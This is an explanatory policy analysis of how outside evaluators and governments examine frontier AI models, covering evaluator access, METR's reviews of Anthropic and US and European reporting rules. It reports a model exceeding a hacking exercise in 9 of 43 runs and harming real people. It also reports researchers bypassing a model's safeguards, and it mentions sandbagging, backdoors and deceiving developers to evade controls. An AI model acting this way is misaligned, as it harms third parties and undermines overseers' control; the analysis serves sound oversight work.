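Sceptics can cite this as a direct test that the model failed. Epoch AI reads it mainly as evidence that earlier AI tools were already very good, since curl is among the most heavily audited programs in the world and its maintainers had reportedly used several AI scanners before Project Glasswing.

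Curl's result is poor evidence about how Mythos Preview compares with its predecessors on ordinary code, because earlier tools may already have found most of curl's serious flaws. If curl had contained 20 and those tools had found 19, a perfect model could find only one more, and a mediocre model might find it too. The result also doesn't show that any single older model was as good, because curl's maintainers had used several tools over a long period.

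The maintainers also remarked that there were few false alarms. Four of the five reports were wrong, but five reports take little time to check, and other tools can produce far more. Cloudflare, another partner, also noticed few false alarms. Epoch AI suggests that the model's skill at exploitation helps reduce false alarms, because the model can test a suspected flaw by trying to attack it.

Fewer false reports could matter a lot even if the model finds no additional flaws. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an engineer needs two hours to check a report. A tool that produces 100 reports, 10 of them correct, requires 20 hours of checking per real flaw. A tool that finds the same 10 flaws in 20 reports requires four. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview's advantage in discovery probably lies mostly in saving checking time and in better judgement of which flaws are serious. Anthropic's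 claim of a leap is well supported for exploitation, but for discovery the public evidence is consistent with anything from a modest to a large improvement.

### What different kinds of access can establish

Epoch AI worked from published results. Evaluators who can examine a model themselves learn more, but how much more depends on what the developer lets them use. The table compares the main kinds of access.

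| Access | What evaluators can establish | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The public product, after release | How the model behaves with its normal safeguards | Whether a refusal hides a dangerous ability |
| Early access to the model's answers | Obvious weaknesses, in time to fix them | The limit of the model's abilities |
| A version without safeguards | What the model can do when nothing blocks it | How well the product's safeguards work |
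| Written reasoning | Whether a failure looks like a refusal, a mistake or deliberate underperformance | Anything the model does not write down |
| The model's internal workings | Rare answers and abilities that ordinary questions miss | How the company uses and monitors the model |
| Internal documents and interviews | Whether the company's evidence supports its claims | Anything the company did not record or share |

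*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access to the model itself into black-box, grey-box and white-box. With black-box access, evaluators can only send requests and read the output. Grey-box access also lets them see some internal numbers, such as the probability of each possible next token, and train the model further on their own data. With white-box access, they can inspect and change everything inside the network.

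Access to the model's output probabilities can save evaluators a great deal of work. Suppose an agent has to choose between two tools at a certain point, and picks the forbidden one once in 1,000 tries. Evaluators with black-box access need about 3,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing this at least once. With the probabilities, they can read the 0.1% figure from a single run, but only for a choice they thought to examine. Further training can also reveal abilities that a model's safety training has suppressed but not removed.

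Charnock and colleagues define three levels of access based on its depth, the information provided and the time allowed. Even the lowest includes versions of the model without safeguards, its written reasoning, several checkpoints, basic facts about the training data and at least 20 business days. The middle level adds grey-box access and a detailed description of the developer's own tests. The highest adds white-box access, the developer's full test reports and more time. They consider the middle level achievable now, but in January 2026 they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box testing on a closed commercial model.

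More of one kind of access does not always make up for too little of another. Evaluators given a thousand pages of internal reports cannot read them all in a week. Even extensive documentation is unlikely to reveal a backdoor (a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour) if the developer doesn't know about it.

### Ten days with Mythos 5.1

Actual access often falls short of even the lowest level. The paper reports that outside evaluators had only about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In that time, evaluators can run tests they already have, but they usually can't design new ones, adapt their scaffold to the model or repeat a test that went wrong. A reassuring result from such a short evaluation is therefore weak evidence.

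METR tested Mythos 5 on a minimal set of 38 tasks, chosen for speed, and the model did too well on them for METR to find the upper limit of its abilities. METR judged that Mythos 5 probably could not reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. But it based this partly on past trends and a little extra information from Anthropic, and said a more confident assessment would require more time, tests and information.

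METR (2026) had access to Claude Mythos 5.1, with its reasoning visible, for ten business days, half as long as the paper's lowest level provides. Anthropic also supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and let METR interview a staff member. METR ran only a few tests of its own and relied mainly on the material from Anthropic. METR received no payment, but Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. Such a summary is an outside opinion on evidence that comes largely from the developer.

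An unreleased model also has no record of public use. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident, and METR said it would have been less confident without that record. Longer testing before release can only partly replace it.

METR would rather assess a whole company at regular intervals than rush to test each model before its launch. It tried this in a pilot for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. Regular assessments can include models that the company never announces, and they don't force evaluators to finish by a launch date. They are less useful for checking whether a particular announcement is accurate.

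### Why developers limit access

Developers have good reasons for some of these limits. Evaluators can use token probabilities to work out a model's size and design, and leaked notes on how to defeat its safeguards would help criminals. People who evaluate several companies may unintentionally carry one company's methods to another. Long tests occupy the developer's staff and may delay a release. If the developer keeps training the model during those 20 business days, evaluators may test a checkpoint that differs from the released one.

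Attackers also target evaluators. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that METR used to run public models and spent a substantial amount of its credits. In May they probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through an entry point METR had accidentally left exposed. METR (2026) believes the attackers saw nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses and increased its security spending.

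Tests can also harm uninvolved people. AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with its cybersecurity safeguards turned off and internet access on, which was AISI's normal practice at the time. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. AISI disclosed the incident in August and no longer enables internet access as standard. The test revealed behaviour that might never have appeared with the safeguards on, but it also supports the developers' argument that evaluators need strict controls.

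Charnock and colleagues think that companies can manage most of these risks with methods that other industries already use. Evaluators can work on the developer's premises or through a connection that keeps the weights on the developer's servers. Companies can also log what evaluators open, close their accounts automatically and limit each person to the material they need. These measures do little about the commercial reason for secrecy, which is that a full account of the evidence might help competitors.

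### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Access to internal documents can change an evaluator's mind. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers catastrophes that could result from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. It argues that the company's models were unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the damage from other kinds of misalignment. Anthropic still raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low", as ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out.

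In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR reviewers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Outsiders can learn little from Anthropic's verdict alone if the company would probably have reached the same one about a more dangerous model.

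An argument that models are safe because their capabilities are limited also goes out of date quickly. The review covered models as they stood in mid-July but was published on 20 October. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grew about 1.8-fold between those dates. Anthropic's newer models may still be safe, but METR's main reason for accepting the July verdict had weakened by the time the review came out.

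The reviewers read an internal version of the report, which included examples that Anthropic left out of the public version. Those examples led them to conclude that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so readers of the public version would probably have been too optimistic. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. The reviewers described their work as "relatively lightweight" and changed none of their conclusions during the company's checks.

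The terms have since changed. In October 2026, six METR evaluators moved into Anthropic's offices with access similar to an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. Anthropic can still require them to redact some sensitive findings. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information could help malicious users and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive.

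Deeper access soon led to a sharper disagreement. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe through automated research, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The same day, METR published a heavily redacted assessment of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Despite the redactions, METR could state its main conclusions freely and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out, so readers know roughly what is missing. But they have to trust METR's reading of that evidence, much of which METR says has several plausible interpretations.

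Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR does not deserve that trust, because it has too few staff, is too close to the company and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but bank supervisors get their authority from the law, while METR can examine Anthropic only as long as Anthropic agrees.

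METR's two recent reviews both contain conclusions that Anthropic would probably have preferred not to read, which is evidence that METR doesn't simply approve what the company does. METR could still be biased in subtler ways, such as using gentler wording or being reluctant to suspect friends of hiding something. The best check would be for a second evaluator with different ties to repeat the work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Anthropic says it is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and is talking to Hugging Face. To repeat one another's tests, these evaluators would need access to the same checkpoint, even after Anthropic has replaced it with a newer one.

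## What may governments see or demand before a release?

Evaluators such as METR need a developer's consent to access a model, but a government can require access by law. The US government has mostly asked developers for access, while the EU and some US states legally require certain reports. But in June 2026 the US government forced two of Anthropic's models off the market, so it may demand more than its official rules state.

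### Executive Order 14409

President Donald Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. The text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 60 days to set up the following arrangement:

1. Agencies build a classified set of tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides how capable a model has to be to count as a "covered frontier model".
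2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still developing qualifies.
3. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to help protect critical infrastructure such as power grids and banks.

Under the order, the 30 days run up to the release to partners, though news reports often describe them as a period before public release. If a developer plans a limited preview for partners on 1 March and a general release on 29 March, the government could have the model from 30 January, 58 days before the public does.

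Thirty days is long by current standards. It contains at least 20 business days, the minimum that Charnock and colleagues recommend for outside evaluators, and is slightly longer than the four weeks METR had with GPT-5. But "up to 30 days" sets no minimum, so the period could be as short as one afternoon. The order's tests cover only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

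An earlier, unsigned draft had allowed 90 days, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*. The difference matters to developers because rivals' models keep improving. At the current pace, their time horizons grow about 1.2-fold in 30 days and 1.8-fold in 90.

The order also rules out using its frontier-model section to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This gives developers only limited protection, because the clause does not affect officials' powers under other laws, and another clause says that the order creates no rights anyone can enforce against the government in court.

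Breaking Defense (2026) argued that developers cannot opt out of the NSA's oversight, because the order directs the agency to build its tests whether or not companies take part. This is true of building the tests, but the order does not require companies to hand over unreleased models. Without a company's help, the NSA might have to wait until it could access the model as a customer.

### The testing agreements of May 2026

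Some developers were already giving the government early access. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. The agreements let CAISI test models for national security risks before public release, including in classified settings, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). Earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic gave the government access to major models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the earlier agreements did not require anyone to publish the test results.

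Within days, officials told CAISI's staff to take down the web page about the new agreements and gave no explanation. Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026) linked this to a dispute over whether the Commerce Department or the security agencies should test advanced AI. The order settled part of that dispute in favour of the security agencies. It let the NSA's director decide which models qualify and gave the Commerce Department only a consulting role. However, CAISI continued to test models that summer.

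President Joe Biden's October 2023 order required developers of the most powerful models to report safety test results to the government. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and his administration called the reporting requirement too burdensome. The 2026 order brought back early government scrutiny in a narrower and officially voluntary form.

### The directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

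The first major test of the "voluntary" approach came ten days after Trump signed the order. On 9 June, Anthropic had released two versions of one model: Claude Fable 5, with strong safeguards, for the public, and Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for selected partners who defend computer systems. On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent the company a directive that barred every foreign national from using either model, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The directive was based on export controls, the laws that restrict sending sensitive technology to foreigners.

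Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality right away, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern.

The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic, they had essentially asked the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Fable 5 identified several flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

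If Anthropic's tests are right, the bypass gave attackers nothing new. Anthropic had a strong incentive to play down the problem, but it named the models it had tried, so anyone with the report could repeat the comparison. The government did not publish its reasons in as much detail, so outsiders can't tell whether it knew of something worse or overreacted.

The government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic said that CAISI had tested the old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong.

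Early government testing did not protect Anthropic from the directive. In the weeks before the launch, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and others had helped test Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours in total. After the launch, a single report from another company prompted the government to act. Giving officials early access gives a developer a chance to fix problems, but officials may still intervene after the model is released.

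Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that some people saw the directive as further punishment for Anthropic, which was already fighting the Pentagon over military uses of its models. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus instead blamed Anthropic's habit of describing its product as a weapon, saying that "eventually a government takes you at your word".

Girnus's point also affects whether warnings of danger should be read as marketing. If a warning can lead a government to take a model off the market, a company takes a bigger risk by warning about a harmless model, so warnings become somewhat better evidence of danger. But one directive with undisclosed reasons does not show how large the risk of removal is.

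### GPT-5.6 Sol's two-week preview

OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's models were offline. The White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy asked OpenAI to limit the launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). On 26 June, OpenAI gave a small group of partners access to the model, including its strongest version, Sol. Quartz (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that there were 20 partners and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff the government was approving access "customer by customer".

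OpenAI's public wording was softer. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) says that the company told the government about the partners' participation and started with a preview at the government's request. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI told Fortune it supplied names and the government gave feedback. OpenAI also objected to making such a process the long-term default, saying it keeps the best tools from people who defend computer systems, among others.

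CAISI tested the model during the preview, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July, OpenAI announced that everyone would get the model. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reported the general release on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. OpenAI had promised general availability "in the coming weeks" and kept that promise despite the government's involvement.

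A reader of OpenAI's safety policy would not have predicted the restriction. The company had found that Sol did not reach its Critical level for cybersecurity. In tests on two web browsers, the model found flaws and some building blocks of an attack but never produced a complete attack. OpenAI had already released its first model rated High for cybersecurity in February. Some reports wrongly called Sol the first, a status that could have explained the government's special interest.

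The order gave the government no power to stop OpenAI's launch. Axios' *Scoop* on the end of the restrictions described the administration as giving a green light, but a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. That was true of the order, but OpenAI had just seen the Commerce Department use a different law to remove a competitor's product.

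A rough calculation shows how such a threat can influence a voluntary decision. Suppose a company can accept 13 days of limited release, or refuse and risk a directive that takes its model offline for 18 days, about as long as Fable 5 was unavailable. If only lost days matter, the company should agree when it thinks the chance of a directive is above 13/18, or 72%. If it also counts the directive's damage to its reputation and planned stock market listing as equal to 40 more lost days, the threshold falls to 13/58, or 22%. The 40 days are invented, and OpenAI may have had other reasons to agree, such as wanting a say in the rules officials were still writing.

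The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the order created a licensing system that is involuntary in practice, and that the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 confirmed this. The two cases show that the government can delay or withdraw a model without a licensing law. They are weaker evidence that the order gave it this ability, because the directive on Fable used export controls that officials could have applied without any order.

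### The unpublished framework

The order also called for a detailed framework for the voluntary reviews. The administration had finished it by early August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, and went through it with companies at the White House on 4 August. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller firms attended. The White House did not plan to publish the framework, as Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that day, and the order does not require it to. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked, in the legal publication Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions*, which models it covers and who has been allowed to read it.

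Most public information about the framework comes from unnamed people who attended or heard about the meetings. They told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that it covers only closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps private) that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework apparently doesn't clearly define the last two conditions. During the 30 days, the models would stay in high-security environments, with limited employee access and detailed logs of who used them. Officials from several agencies would take part in the review.

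Officials also encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the ones they would release. This reduces the risk that the government approves of one checkpoint and customers get another. However, it leaves less time to fix any problems the testers find, and it does nothing about dangers during development, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported the exemption for open models, which is hard to justify on safety grounds alone. A company can switch off a closed model, as Anthropic did, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. A dangerous open model therefore needs review before release more than a closed one does. However, many of the strongest open models are Chinese, and a voluntary American review would probably slow only their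 American competitors.

### Arguments for and against secrecy

There are good reasons to keep the tests themselves secret. A developer that knew the tasks could train its model to do well or badly on them, and a list of the attacks that most worry the NSA would help attackers. Companies may also refuse to share unreleased models unless officials protect their trade secrets. The order provides for confidentiality, and the White House has defended its approach as a sensible balance between innovation and security. Consulting the public on every rule could also be too slow, because it could take longer than the few months between one leading model and the next.

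None of this explains why the procedure has to be secret. The government could keep the test questions secret and still publish who decides, how long they have and how a company can object. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who called the secrecy "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

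Secrecy also favours the companies that attended the meetings, because they know which models qualify while a start-up has to guess. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that groups on both the left and right wanted the framework published, and that the administration largely left out open-source developers when it previewed the document. The exemption makes their exclusion matter less, but a start-up that hasn't decided whether to publish its weights needs to know the rules for both choices.

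Allied governments have a similar problem, because in August it was unclear whether a foreign government could be a trusted partner. Conner asks whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with other countries. If it does, evaluators such as the UK's AI Security Institute could lose the early access that produces some of the best public evidence about new models.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the NSA director's power to both set the standard and decide whether a model meets it, because nobody outside the agency can catch a mistake. The federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluations, while government agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and take no money from the developers whose models they would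 assess.

The proposal would make the process more independent of AI companies than of the government. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose the centres and already pays them for other work. Even so, a second team of experts could find technical errors, which matters when one classified result can determine how a company releases its main product.

The federation also wants published criteria for trusted partners, who get the most capable models first. A hospital network can't currently find out how to qualify. A bank that gets a strong model a month early can repair its software before attackers can use anything similar, so the choice of partners affects the safety of everyone left out.

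The Congressional Research Service warns that major developers could decline to take part, and that 30 days might not be enough to find the risks. It also notes that the order provides no new money, and that a government store of sensitive information about models would attract attackers. Congress could make testing compulsory, and members have proposed bills that would do so for some models.

### Reporting duties in Europe, California and New York

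Other governments have set out their demands in published laws. The EU's AI Act sets stricter duties for developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. They must test these models, reduce serious risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. The duties began on 2 August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. The European Commission has had the power to enforce the duties since August 2026. Its 2025 proposal to delay parts of the Act mainly concerned high-risk applications, such as hiring software.

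The Act's requirements are broad, so the EU also has a voluntary Code of Practice that describes one way to meet them. A developer that signs the code's safety chapter gives the Commission's AI Office a report on each model's risks and safeguards by the time it releases the model in the EU. In some cases the developer can send an interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days later. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, but it still has to follow the Act.

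California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure, and places most duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish their safety policy and, when they release a model, a report that includes a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025. Amendments in March 2026 brought it closer to California's law and set 1 January 2027 as its starting date.

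| | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before or at release | Notice to the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass the computing limit; under the code, a risk report to the AI Office | A public report | A public report |
| After a serious incident | Under the code, a first report to the AI Office within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | A report to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | A report to a new office in the Department of Financial Services within 72 hours, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
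| Does internal use count? | Disputed | Yes, with regular summaries to the state | Yes, on a similar pattern |
| Strongest penalty or power | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, and orders to restrict or withdraw a model | Fines of up to $1 million per violation | Fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |

None of these laws requires a developer to wait for approval before a release, but they differ greatly in what an authority can do afterwards. For a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue, the largest EU fine would be $600 million, while California's maximum for a single violation is $1 million. The EU can also order a company to withdraw a model, but it must follow a published procedure. Anthropic asked for roughly this kind of procedure when it objected to the American directive.

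The EU AI Act is unclear about whether it covers a powerful model that a company uses internally but never sells. The Act excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market. A passage in its introduction also exempts models that a company uses purely for its own internal processes, but then adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties.

California's law more explicitly requires a large developer to send the state a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The public doesn't see these summaries. Most of the law's categories of reportable incident require death, injury or a catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face injured no one, so it would probably have to qualify under the remaining category, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a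 much greater risk of catastrophe.

### When each authority would learn about one model

Suppose that Larkfield, the invented company, is large enough for all these rules to apply to it. It starts using a new model internally on 1 December 2026, gives it to American partners for their everyday work on 1 March 2027 and releases it worldwide on 29 March.

The European Commission could be the first to learn of the model, because Larkfield has to notify it once the company knows that training will pass the computing limit. That may be months before December. During the winter, California would receive a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use. If Larkfield agrees and the model qualifies, the US government could start testing it on 30 January. Larkfield's public reports under California and New York law would be due by 1 March. California's law treats giving a model to outside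 users as a release unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. If Larkfield has signed the EU's code, its risk report to the AI Office would be due by 29 March.

Of these authorities, only the US government would have the model itself before release, and only with Larkfield's consent. The others would mostly have documents that Larkfield had written.

If Larkfield decided in February to keep the model for its own research, the public reports would never be due. The federal review would also lose its purpose, because it prepares for a release to partners. California and New York would still receive their summaries, but these depend on Larkfield's own assessments, so they would leave out any danger that Larkfield's tests missed.
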